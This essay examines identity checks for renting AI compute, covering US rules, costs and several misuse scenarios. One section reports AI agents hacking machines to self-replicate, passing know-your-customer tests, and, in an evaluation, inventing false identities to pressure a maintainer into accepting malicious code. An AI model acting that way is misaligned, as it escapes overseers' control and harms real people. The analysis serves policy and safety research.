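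But the comparison with banks is probably unfair. Nearly all the banks in the survey had 500 to 3,000 people working on these reviews, and most completed only 2,000 to 4,000 a month. That is at most about eight reviews per employee a month, a pace that fits investigations of complicated corporate clients better than routine checks on individuals. A cloud company would need a similar investigation for a customer owned through several layers of foreign companies, but it would hardly need one for a student.

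The two sides were even further apart on the cost of setting up the system. The department assumed that a manager could design a company's procedures in two weeks, for $9,440. One of the coalition's members estimated that a small provider would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million. The provider would have to rebuild its sign-up process, connect it to an identity-verification service and store the documents securely. The company that made this estimate has an interest in a high number, but two weeks of a manager's time clearly does not cover that work.

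Even the department's $39 is more than some customers spend. At the rental price Cruz quotes, one B200 costs about $6.25 an hour, so a student who rents it for an afternoon pays about $25. The provider would lose money on her unless she came back. For a customer who spends $200,000, even the most expensive bank review would add only about 2 percent. A threshold therefore solves most of this problem, as long as a small provider does not have to build the whole system for its one or two large customers.

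The department considered exempting small companies but decided against it because malicious customers could use them to attack the wider network. It offered an exemption to providers with a good programme for preventing abuse. CCIA complained that the department could withdraw this exemption at any time, without notice or a right of appeal, and predicted that many companies would therefore choose identity checks even if other safeguards worked better. CCIA also expected providers to drop free security services that small businesses and civil society groups use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) also warned of the burden on small businesses.

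Several commenters doubted that the money would improve security much. They cited the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the US president and had concluded in 2023 that checks on foreign cloud customers were unlikely to reduce abuse. The committee was considering hackers, who can work from a few cheap servers and quickly replace any they lose. Its conclusion applies less to large training runs, because someone who needs thousands of AI chips for weeks cannot replace them so easily.

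Microsoft had earlier suggested know-your-customer rules for AI compute, but even it thought the proposal went too far. Friedman (2024) reports in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers* that the company asked the department to remove data collection it considered burdensome and ineffective.

### Customers who might leave

A foreign customer who dislikes the identity check can look for a provider in another country. ITIF expected law-abiding customers to do so, and the Center for Democracy & Technology feared that some would end up with less secure services. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) also worried about American providers' competitiveness and pointed to foreign laws that restrict sharing data with the US government.

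Europe was a particular concern. European privacy law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, which is hard to reconcile with keeping every customer's details for two years. ITIF noted that France's security rules for cloud services already in effect shut American companies out of some business, because French officials feared that the US government could get access to the data. A new reporting duty would have given those officials another reason to exclude American companies.

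It is hard to know how many customers would act as predicted. Moving a large AI project is expensive, and another provider may not have enough chips. Allison and Triolo thought American officials could fairly answer that the AI reporting rules would at first apply to only a handful of foreign companies, and that most of the important developers in friendly countries had already voluntarily agreed to share similar information.

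Some supporters of identity checks share this worry. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity requirement as important for national security, but advised the department to postpone the reporting of AI training until allied countries had similar rules. If only American providers had to report, they argued, both honest and malicious developers would have a reason to go elsewhere. American providers would then lose customers, and the government would learn less about what those customers were training. A reporting threshold would not prevent this, because the developers with the most to report are also the ones foreign providers would most like to attract. Common rules among allies would help more, though a country could still profit by staying out.

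### Who decides who may build AI

Opponents of checks also argue that if AI becomes important to the economy and to politics, people who cannot build it will depend on those who can. Building it takes compute, and a few companies supply most of that. Once the law makes access depend on a customer's identity, those companies and the governments that regulate them can decide who may compete. They may use this power well at first, but the records and procedures will remain when a different government takes office.

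Allison and Triolo write that even American allies might be wary of letting Washington order a cloud company to cut off an AI developer if outsiders didn't know how the government made such decisions. The French experts who advised President Macron feared that the plan would strengthen American dominance by slowing AI development in other countries. France also had a commercial interest because the French start-up Mistral AI was competing with the American companies.

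Compliance costs could concentrate the market further. A million-dollar expense that is trivial for Amazon is serious for a small provider. If small providers close or stop serving individuals, customers the large companies refuse will have fewer alternatives.

Decentralised training appeals to many people as a way out of this dependence. Kryś and colleagues discuss the idea that cheap models owned by their contributors could protect individuals and nations from losing economic and political influence. They add that such networks could learn from private data without collecting it in one place, which might produce models better suited to local needs. An identity check on every contributor would discourage some people from taking part, and someone would have to decide who may join.

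Defenders of checks can answer that requiring identification is different from requiring permission. Banks must know who their customers are, but that doesn't mean the government chooses who may have an account. A rule could require providers to verify large customers but let them refuse service only on published grounds, with a right of appeal. The 2024 proposal was less careful because it combined identification with a power to block accounts. Even under a better rule, a provider that fears a penalty can still find another reason to refuse a customer.

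Cost also excludes far more people from frontier AI than any identity check would. Pooled networks remain far behind the large companies, and Kryś and colleagues expect those companies to keep their lead. Anonymous access therefore currently does little to break their control of the most capable models. It does more for people who adapt open-weight models, and a high threshold would exempt most of them from identity checks.

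Secrecy can also help the powerful. If nobody has to reveal who is using a very large cluster, a government or a rich company can build a dangerous system on it without rivals or the public finding out. Checking the identities of only the largest users might therefore limit concentrated power, if someone independent can see the results.

The threshold is a weaker answer for a large network, where thousands of people might each contribute a small amount of compute to a run that exceeds the limit in total. Covering such a run would mean identifying every contributor or forbidding the project. Yet of all the competitors to the large companies that could emerge from anonymous access, such a network would be the most serious.

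### Montana's right to compute

Montana has turned part of the case for open access into law. Its governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Lawmakers reasoned in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) that the state constitution's rights to property and free expression include a right to own and use computing technology.

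The law protects people who privately own or use "computational resources" for lawful purposes. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), government restrictions that infringe on their rights must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* describe this as an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The section gives four examples:

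- making sure that critical infrastructure controlled by AI has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from someone who knowingly distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content;
- preventing nuisances from the physical infrastructure of data centres.

The list is open-ended, so Montana could argue that preventing a cyberattack or the development of a weapon also qualifies. A court would first have to decide whether an identity check restricts the use of computing. The check may only delay someone with accepted documents, but it can amount to a ban for someone without them. If the court found that the check is a restriction, Montana would have a better chance of defending a rule for very large clusters than one for every rented GPU, because checking only large customers would be less restrictive.

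The act's protection has two large gaps. It limits only what the government may do, so a cloud company can still ask every customer in Montana for a passport. It also does not override federal law, as BillTrack50 notes in its summary, so providers in Montana would have had to follow the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal if the department had adopted it.

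## Which kinds of misuse could an identity check stop?

An identity check works best against a large customer whom the law already bars from renting, if the check identifies the customer's real owners. It is much less effective against people who need only a few chips, including most criminals who adapt AI models. For hackers who rent ordinary servers, it mainly gives investigators more records.

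### What anonymity adds

Someone who can't rent chips anonymously can still download an open-weight model and run it on a gaming PC. Anonymous compute is therefore dangerous only to the extent that it lets that person do more than this. Researchers call this added danger marginal risk, and Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised training by it. They argue that governments may not need to intervene if pooled networks stay well behind the frontier and defences improve in time, especially as decentralisation also has benefits.

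The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has made similar comparisons on other subjects. In one study in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without scientific training tried to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet, which suggests a substantial marginal risk. Another study compared chatbots with ordinary web searches on political questions and found almost no difference in what people believed afterward, which suggests very little marginal risk.

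There seems to be no such experiment on anonymous compute, so the comparison has to rely on arithmetic and a few incidents. As free models improve, a criminal also gains less from training one. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

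A gaming PC can't hold the largest free models. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 336 gigabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter, roughly ten times what the best gaming cards have. One rented machine with eight H100s has enough. So for many people, anonymous rental expands what they can run more than what they can train.

The table gives the result for five kinds of misuse.

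| Misuse | Compute needed | What a provider could see | What a check would do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival state's company trains a large model | Thousands of AI chips for months | A very large customer and its contract | Prevent many deals, if the law forbids them | Renting is documented; military use is inferred |
| A developer hides a large run | 10²⁵ FLOP or more, perhaps split among providers | Only its own share of the run | Help trace it; prevent it only if someone combines the records | Inferred |
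| Criminals adapt an open-weight model | A gaming card or one rented machine | A small, ordinary customer | Usually neither | Weak safeguards are documented; the role of rented chips is inferred |
| Attackers rent servers for intrusions | A few ordinary servers | Payment, logins and network traffic | Rarely prevent it; sometimes help trace it | Documented |
| An AI system obtains compute for itself | One AI chip or more | A new account, or nothing if the AI breaks in | Perhaps prevent a purchase; do nothing about a break-in | Shown in tests; inferred elsewhere |

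### Companies from a rival state

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) is also concerned about rented chips, because training AI models on them could help military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction programmes in China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

Chinese companies that could not buy the chips rented them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Jacobs's *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore* cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres belonging to non-Chinese operators. In July 2026, White House official Michael Kratsios accused another Chinese developer,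 Moonshot AI, of using servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*.

Alibaba and ByteDance did not need anonymity to rent computing power. The data-centre operators apparently knew who they were, and one data-centre executive in Singapore called the arrangement an obvious choice for Chinese companies. An identity check would have changed nothing when the rentals appeared to be legal. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

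The remote access rule of November 2026 makes the identity check much more useful, because a chip exporter now has to consider who will use the data centre it supplies. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects the exporter to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies indirectly own or control them. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead.

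Customers of this kind are hard to overlook. Moonshot reportedly discussed renting clusters of at least 8,000 Nvidia chips from a European data centre, mainly to run models rather than train them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 of them would have a combined TPP of 288 million, 24 times the limit in the new rule. At the pace of Covenant's participants, they could perform more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. A provider has the time and money to investigate a customer that size, but it could still miss a Chinese owner behind an intermediary, so it needs to verify more than the name on the contract.

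A gaming PC can't replace such a cluster, so access to rented chips adds a great deal by comparison. But a large company has other options. Jacobs reports that DeepSeek stockpiled enough Nvidia chips before the latest bans to keep training in China, and it is working with Huawei on Chinese chips. Companies can also use smuggled chips. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling its K3 model from Anthropic's Fable, or training it to imitate Fable's outputs. Moonshot would have needed access to Fable to do that, and a check on chip rental would not have prevented that access.

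A strict check would therefore probably slow Chinese developers down rather than stop them. It is harder to say how much it would hinder the Chinese military, because commercial companies made the reported rentals, mostly for commercial models, and BIS's warning is about what access to the chips could make possible.

### A developer hiding a large run

Some laws impose safety duties on developers whose training runs exceed a compute threshold. A developer might try to hide the size of a run to avoid those duties. At the rental price and speed assumed earlier, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 2,400 B200s for three months and cost a little over $30 million. A single B200 would take almost 600 years, so a developer could not do the run on a gaming PC.

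Billing records would make it difficult to hide the run from a single provider. Kryś and colleagues worry about developers who divide a run among several providers, which they call compute structuring. The term recalls how money launderers split a large deposit into small ones. If ten providers each supplied a tenth of the run, each would see a customer with about 240 chips and a bill of about $3 million. That is a large order, but many legitimate companies rent as much.

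Pooled networks' training methods also make it more practical to split a training run across providers. Participants in INTELLECT-1, for example, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice how much data leaves its chips and which addresses it goes to, but Kryś and colleagues think detection would be hard unless providers shared information, and a developer could try to disguise the traffic.

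An identity check could help indirectly when one owner splits a training run among ten companies, each using a different provider. Each provider would record the verified owner, so an authority that received all ten records could add up the compute. Without verified owners, the authority would see ten unrelated companies. To stop the run, it would have to collect the records from every provider, including those in other countries, and add up the compute before the run ended. Otherwise the check would only help establish afterwards who had trained the model.

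The training reports in the 2024 US proposal would have provided some of this information. They were due within 15 days and had to name the model, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024). But a provider that hosted only a tenth of a training run might not have known it had anything to report.

An ordinary identity check would miss a developer that uses its own data centre, because that developer isn't buying compute from a provider. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep similar records of the compute they use internally. The gap matters because the companies most able to pay for a huge training run often own the chips.

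Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to try compute structuring. They infer the danger from what has become technically possible. A well-known company that tried it would take a considerable risk, because its employees would know about the training run and it would eventually want to sell the model.

### Criminals adapting open-weight models

A fraudster might want a model that writes convincing messages in a victim's language, and a hacker might want one that doesn't refuse to write malicious code. Most open-weight models are trained to refuse some requests. AISI reports that basic techniques can undo this training cheaply, and that users can switch off any separate monitoring software. The developer can't fix the weakness later because the model is already on other people's computers.

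Modest fine-tuning may need only a gaming graphics card. Many image generators also run on one, so someone who makes abuse images may never contact a compute provider.

If a criminal does rent a machine, the provider sees a customer using a few chips for a few hours or days, just as it would with a student's project. The provider could learn more by inspecting the customer's data, but that goes beyond an identity check. A criminal who gave a real name would probably pass the check, because most people who commit fraud are not on any list that a cloud company would consult.

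The check also wouldn't be much help after the misuse, because neither a fraudulent message nor a fine-tuned model carries a record of the chips that produced it. Police would normally have to find the suspect first. The provider's records could then show that the suspect had rented chips on a certain date, which might support a case.

Large operations are a partial exception. A gang that runs one of the strongest open-weight models around the clock, perhaps to attack many companies at once, can't do it on a gaming PC. Kryś and colleagues point out that running models at scale usually takes specialised hardware in central clusters, where a provider can intervene. Anonymous rental does help such a gang. But the gang may need only a few machines, and its usage would look much like that of a small company running a chatbot. It could also avoid renting chips by paying a company that hosts the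 model and charges by the token.

AISI's findings show how easily safeguards can be removed and how close free models are to the frontier, but not how often criminals rent chips to take advantage of this. A strict check on everyone might deter a few of them, but it would also burden students and small customers, as described above, and wouldn't affect criminals who use their own gaming cards.

### Attackers who rent servers

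The first US plan for identity checks in the cloud targeted foreign hackers who rented American servers, not AI training. President Trump signed it as Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. His National Security Advisor, O'Brien (2021), said that it closed a longstanding loophole.

Trump's order describes hackers who use rented servers to steal data or attack critical infrastructure. They move to another server and destroy the evidence on the old one before American officials can get information about the account through legal process. Foreign resellers make this easier, since the American company may know the reseller but not the person using the server.

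Trump therefore told the Commerce Department to write rules on verifying foreign customers, which it eventually proposed in 2024. He mainly wanted to deter hackers from using American services and to help investigators find those who did.

An intrusion of this kind needs only a few ordinary servers and no AI chips, so a threshold in FLOP or TPP would not catch the customer. The provider can see logins, payments and traffic volume, but it may struggle to distinguish the attack from normal use unless a victim complains.

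A rented server also puts distance between hackers and their victims, and hackers can abandon it. A gaming PC at home offers neither advantage, however fast it is. Because anonymity is the main attraction, identity checks look more promising here than their effect on access to compute would suggest.

An identity check is still unlikely to prevent this. Someone who breaks into companies for a living can probably also use a stolen identity or a hacked computer, or rent hardware in a country with no checks. The presidential advisory committee mentioned earlier was also doubtful.

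The case for identity checks is stronger for tracing misuse than for preventing it. A hacker who wipes a rented server can't wipe the provider's own records. Even if the name is false, a shared payment source or login address can connect several accounts to one person. Providers already hold much of this information for billing and security. An identity check would mainly add a verified identity, which is also the detail a capable hacker is most likely to fake.

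### An AI system that obtains compute for itself

An AI system would need chips outside its developer's control to keep running against the developer's wishes. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in 2023, comparing such a system to a computer worm that looks for more machines. They suggested that providers verify that whoever obtains compute is a legitimate legal entity.

AISI measures some of the necessary skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. It consists of 20 evaluations, and AISI has reported the trend on 11 of them, covering four things an AI would have to do:

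- obtain a copy of its own parameters;
- obtain compute;
- install itself on that compute;
- stay there.

Some tasks in the 11 evaluations involve buying compute from a cloud provider or passing the know-your-customer checks that financial services require. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time across the evaluations, while two frontier models exceeded 60 percent by summer 2025. The models did best at obtaining compute and money, and had more trouble installing themselves and remaining in place.

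AISI's report gives no separate score for the identity checks, so the strong results on the money and compute tasks don't establish that a model could get past a real provider's check. All the tasks are also simplified. AISI warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being asked.

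Newer experiments have tested a way of getting compute without buying it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), a paper from Palisade Research, describes AI agents that broke into a target machine and installed a working model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent, though both installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, rather than themselves. The older Opus 4 succeeded in 6 percent and GPT-5 in none. A small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, also succeeded in 33 percent while running on a single A100 chip.

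In one demonstration, a copy hacked another machine and installed a further copy there, and the chain continued for three hops. A break-in involves no identity check, because the machine's owner isn't selling anything and may not know about the intrusion.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative". They found two suitable studies, with conflicting results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It covers only models available up to mid-2025, before the improvement that Palisade Research measured. Better evidence may be hard to get, because a fully realistic test would mean letting a model spread across real computers.

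An accident in 2026 came closer to those conditions, though it didn't involve replication. AISI gave agents internet access for a hacking exercise and ran it 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* (2026). One agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and later resumed most of its evaluations with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

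The agent's false identities only had to persuade a stranger online. A check that compares a passport with a live face, or a company with a public register, would be harder to pass. An AI could still use a real person's account, with or without that person's knowledge. Many companies also let AI agents rent compute on their behalf, so the provider can't refuse every customer that is software. But the check can link the account to a person or company who is responsible for it and whom the provider could contact if something went wrong.

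To stop an AI from buying compute, an identity check would have to apply to even very small amounts, since one chip can be enough to run a capable model. The AI might also pay with cryptocurrency on a marketplace or join a permissionless network to avoid providers that check identities. This is an inference, because no one has reported an AI doing so to escape its developer's control. A cloud provider can cut off an account once it discovers the problem, but Kryś and colleagues warn that if a model ran on a fully decentralised network, there might be nobody who could switch it off.

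## How would a know-your-customer scheme for compute work?

A compute provider would identify its largest customers and their owners, check whether their chip use fits their stated plans, and report customers who match a high-risk profile to the government. It could do this without reading their code or data. The provider can measure a customer's compute fairly easily, but finding out who really owns the customer is harder, and it usually can't confirm what a model is learning.

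### The founding proposal

Egan and Heim wrote the founding proposal for such a scheme in 2023, adapting the checks that banks make on their customers. The full checks would apply only to customers whose total use crosses a compute threshold. They suggested starting at roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, so that the cost would fall on companies that can afford it. Providers would normally know about an order of that size in advance. If a customer buys compute gradually, the provider would add up the chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. Customers who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much.

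For each customer above the threshold, the provider records the company's name, legal form, registered address, tax number and governing documents, and collects proof of incorporation and a list of directors and senior managers. For key staff and beneficial owners, it records each person's name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity document number. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the compute for.

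Next, the provider checks these answers against government registers at home and abroad. Beneficial owners include anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company, the usual threshold in banking, and anyone who exercises substantial control over it, even if they own little on paper. If the customer plans to rent the compute to others, the provider also reviews that arrangement, since the real user may be someone else. Register checks will not expose every shell company, so Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators make their own spot checks, which is realistic while there are few customers of this size.

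After access begins, the provider watches for changes. A customer might ask for much more compute than its project should need, or its chips might show the pattern of training when it said it would only run a finished model. Such changes lead the provider to reassess the customer. The provider reports the customer to the government if it matches a high-risk profile, which the government defines. Egan and Heim suggest several factors for the profile:

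- The customer is on a US sanctions list or the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations under special export restrictions.
- It has strong links to a country of concern. Its owners may live there, a director may hold a post at a research institution there, or large amounts of data may flow there.
- Nobody can tell where its money comes from.
- It comes from a country that the international standard-setter for anti-money-laundering rules considers high-risk.
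- It requests far more compute than developers normally use for the most advanced models.

A provider can check a sanctions list in seconds, but it needs judgement to decide whether a link to a country is "strong". A report does not have to end the contract. If the source of funding is unclear, for instance, the provider could first ask the customer to explain it. The provider keeps a record both when it grants access and when it refuses.

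Finally, providers compare information to catch customers who spread their work among several of them. Competitors who exchange customer lists may break US antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want the government to publish guidance on what they may share. They point out that US authorities had already accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. It would work only if both lists identified the customer in the same way, so providers would have to compare verified owners as well as company names.

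Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, proposed also monitoring customers below the threshold. Every six months, American providers would tell the Commerce Department how much AI compute customers in each region had rented. A sudden rise in small rentals by customers in China might mean that developers there were splitting up large projects, or that they were sending small jobs abroad to free their own chips for training. Officials could use the totals to decide where to investigate, though the totals would not identify individual customers.

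### What later rules adopted

Several parts of the design appear in later US rules, although it is hard to tell how much their drafters took from the paper. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal also included ownership checks and training reports, but it applied the identity checks to foreign customers of every size. Egan and Heim wanted thorough checks on the largest customers from any country, possibly with a lighter check for everyone else.

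In a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it a condition that the buyer use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

The remote access rule of November 2026 comes closest to the original treatment of ownership, because it requires checks for both direct and indirect owners. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) places this duty on foreign data centres as well as chip exporters. The rule also covers intermediaries, including companies that train models on behalf of a restricted company, as the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. It can apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a company, according to the National Law Review.

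The rule leaves out much of the rest of the scheme. It has no threshold based on the size of a training run, and it does not cover compute rented from data centres inside the United States, as the National Law Review notes. It is also stricter towards China than Egan and Heim recommended. They opposed a blanket ban and wanted to restrict only organisations on the Entity List, while the rule requires a licence for large-scale access by almost any company headquartered in China.

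### The provider as intermediary

In 2024, Heim, Egan and colleagues proposed a wider role for compute providers. Governments had started to require reports from AI developers but had few ways to check those reports. A provider stands between the developer and the government and can see some of what the developer does. Airlines play a similar role when they verify passengers' identities, keep records and refuse boarding to people who break the rules.

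Heim and colleagues propose four roles for compute providers. A provider *secures* its data centre to prevent theft of the models inside. It *keeps records* so that investigators can find out who trained a model after an accident or a crime. It *verifies* what customers claim. If a developer says it trained several small models, each below a reporting threshold, the provider can check whether its usage looks more like one large run. And it *enforces* rules by slowing or ending access, for example when a developer has not told the government about a training run it is legally required to report.

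A provider could take on some of these roles without the others. It could keep records without analysing them and hand them over only if a court ordered it to. It could also cut off a customer because of information from the police, without having noticed anything itself. Governments can therefore choose how much power to give providers, and record keeping alone is much less intrusive than all four roles together.

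The roles also differ in how practical they are. The table gives the ratings that Heim and colleagues made in 2024.

| Task | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Protect models from theft | Feasible against ordinary attackers | Expert hackers working for a state could probably still get in |
| Keep records | Highly feasible | Providers already do so for billing and fraud prevention |
| Verify large customers' identities | Likely feasible | There are few of them, so each can get a thorough check |
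| Recognise large-scale training | Likely feasible | It leaves a pattern in technical data |
| Measure compute | Feasible | Bills record chips and hours |
| Confirm the training data, model design or safety tests | Not yet possible | The provider would have to see code or data |
| Cut off a customer | Highly feasible | The provider controls the machines |
| Cut off one particular model | Not yet possible | The provider would have to know which model is running |

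### Recognising a training run from outside

Training and running a model put different loads on a data centre. In ordinary training, thousands of chips exchange results after every step, so they are busy at the same moments and send each other data at regular intervals. This often continues for weeks, with little communication with the outside world. When a company runs a finished model for the public, the chips send answers to many internet addresses and have less to do at night. Each copy of the model needs only a small group of chips, so the copies can be in different data centres.

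A provider can see these differences in network traffic and power use. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such data to make their services run better. Amazon and others also detect customers who mine cryptocurrency in violation of their terms of service, which Heim and Egan take as evidence that the general approach works.

Software can do some of the sorting. Heim and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a program on technical data from more than 3,000 computing jobs. The program was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten AI model designs a job was running. But the researchers had mostly created the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and real customers' jobs are more varied.

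Even 95 percent accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider hosts 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of which are training runs that it must report, and the software misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. It would flag nine or ten of the real training runs and about 50 other jobs, so roughly five out of six flags would be false. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that customers declare what they are doing, that software compare the declaration with the data, and that staff follow up when the result is unclear.

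A customer could also try to disguise a training run, for instance by using its chips less efficiently, but the waste might be too expensive on a project that costs tens of millions of dollars. It would be cheaper to split the run between clusters with the methods of pooled networks, so that each cluster would appear to be training a smaller model.

### Measuring how much compute a customer used

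To convert chip-hours into operations, the provider has to allow for how hard the chips worked:

possible FLOP = number of chips × top speed × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that they actually reach. The provider knows the first three numbers from the order and can assume a typical value for the fourth. For more precision, it can read the counters built into the chips or measure power use and memory traffic.

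The result is an upper limit for any one model, because the customer may have trained several. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment before the final training run, and may use two to four times as much compute in total as that run takes. Heim and colleagues advise providers to record the speed of computation as well as the total, because a developer could train a model partly with one provider and then move it to the next. Each provider would see a modest total, but could still tell from the speed that the customer was able to do a very large run.

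The provider still can't tell from any of this whether a customer is training a model to translate novels or to design toxins. Confidential computing might solve this. It uses a protected area of the chip, which the H100 already has, to hide the customer's work even from the provider. In principle, the customer could use it to prove a single fact, such as that it ran a required safety test, without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues report that nobody had fully tested this in commercial use. Until someone does, confidential computing mainly makes it harder for providers to see what their customers are doing.

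### Why renting is easier to control than selling

A chip seller loses control of the chips after the sale, while a cloud provider can end access at any time. Heim and Egan add that the provider can keep checking the customer's country and identity throughout the contract, and can measure how much compute the customer uses. For these reasons they opposed banning Chinese customers from American clouds. A Chinese company that buys chips a few at a time can combine them into a large cluster that no American can switch off, but a company that rents chips remains visible to the provider and depends on it for access.

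The argument is convincing for access to hardware, but it applies less to the models trained on it. Cutting off a customer's account does not recover a model the customer has already downloaded. The control also works only while the provider is subject to a government that wants to use it. US law long treated renting hardware more leniently than selling it. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

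### Providers as informants

A provider that measures its customers' work and reports on it to the government becomes an informant on those who pay it for a private service. Egan and Heim do not describe how a customer would learn about a report or contest it. Their high-risk profile could also flag people who have done nothing wrong, such as a director with a lawful post at a Chinese university. A provider will probably report doubtful cases if it can be penalized for staying silent but not for reporting too much.

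Governments could also use the information for other purposes, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge the danger of overreach. They cite a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to help the intelligence services, and a 2022 case in which the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers of either country's providers have reason to worry about how governments might use what providers are required to report.

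Defenders can fairly reply that providers must already report some crimes, such as the storage of child abuse images, and that the proposed scheme would cover only a small number of companies. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most of the data themselves and report only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. For a customer in an allied country, the report could go to that country's government instead of the US government. They also want a process for appeals.

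Egan and Heim go further and argue that their approach requires no privacy trade-off, because providers already know how much compute each customer uses. Providers do already know a customer's chip-hours, but not an owner's home address, and a report to a government could expose trade secrets.

### A start-up asks for 2,000 H100s

Suppose a start-up wants to rent 2,000 H100s for 60 days to train a language model for hospitals. That is 2.88 million chip-hours, which would cost $14.4 million at the $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, though probably less today. They wrote that anyone who wanted more than 512 chips usually had to negotiate with the provider.

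Sixty days are 5,184,000 seconds, and an H100's top speed on 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations per second. If every chip ran at top speed, the total would be:

2,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 40 percent utilisation, which is more realistic, the start-up would get about 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is eight or nine times the compute used to train Covenant-72B, and enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on almost 10 trillion tokens.

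The order is large, but the full checks might not apply to it. Heim and Egan first suggested a threshold equal to GPT-4's compute and later supported one of 10²⁶ FLOP. The start-up would use about a fifth of the first amount and 4 percent of the second. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the outcome would depend on how the provider counts, since the order is just above that amount at top speed and well below it at 40 percent of top speed. Suppose the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider cautiously counts at top speed, so it has to open a file.

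The provider can easily collect the start-up's papers and compare them with a public register, but identifying its owners takes longer. Two founders hold 35 percent each, so both are beneficial owners, and an investment company holds the other 30 percent. If one woman owns all of the investment company, she is a beneficial owner too. If she owns half of it, her indirect share is only 15 percent, and the provider has to find out whether she nevertheless controls the start-up.

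The provider also asks who is paying, whether the start-up will rent any of the chips to others, and who will use the finished model. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) similarly recommends asking, under the new US rule, who ultimately benefits from the computing rather than who signed the contract. Finally, the provider records what normal use should look like, in this case 2,000 chips working together around the clock with little outside traffic.

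If all the answers check out, the provider keeps the file and reports nothing. The table shows how the provider might respond to problems. Its entries are plausible readings of the proposal, since the government would have to define the triggers.

| What the provider finds | Likely response |
|---|---|
| An owner is on the Entity List | Report it and withhold the chips unless the government allows the deal |
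| The investment company won't say where its money comes from | Ask again, then report it and possibly refuse access |
| The start-up secretly rents 500 of the chips to another company | Identify that company and report it if it matches the high-risk profile |
| After a month, the start-up asks for 10,000 more chips | Recalculate the total and ask what has changed |
| The chips begin to send answers to thousands of internet addresses | Ask why; the start-up may have finished early and launched its product |
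| A founder logs in from Beijing for three days | Probably nothing if she is at a conference; report it if other links to China appear |

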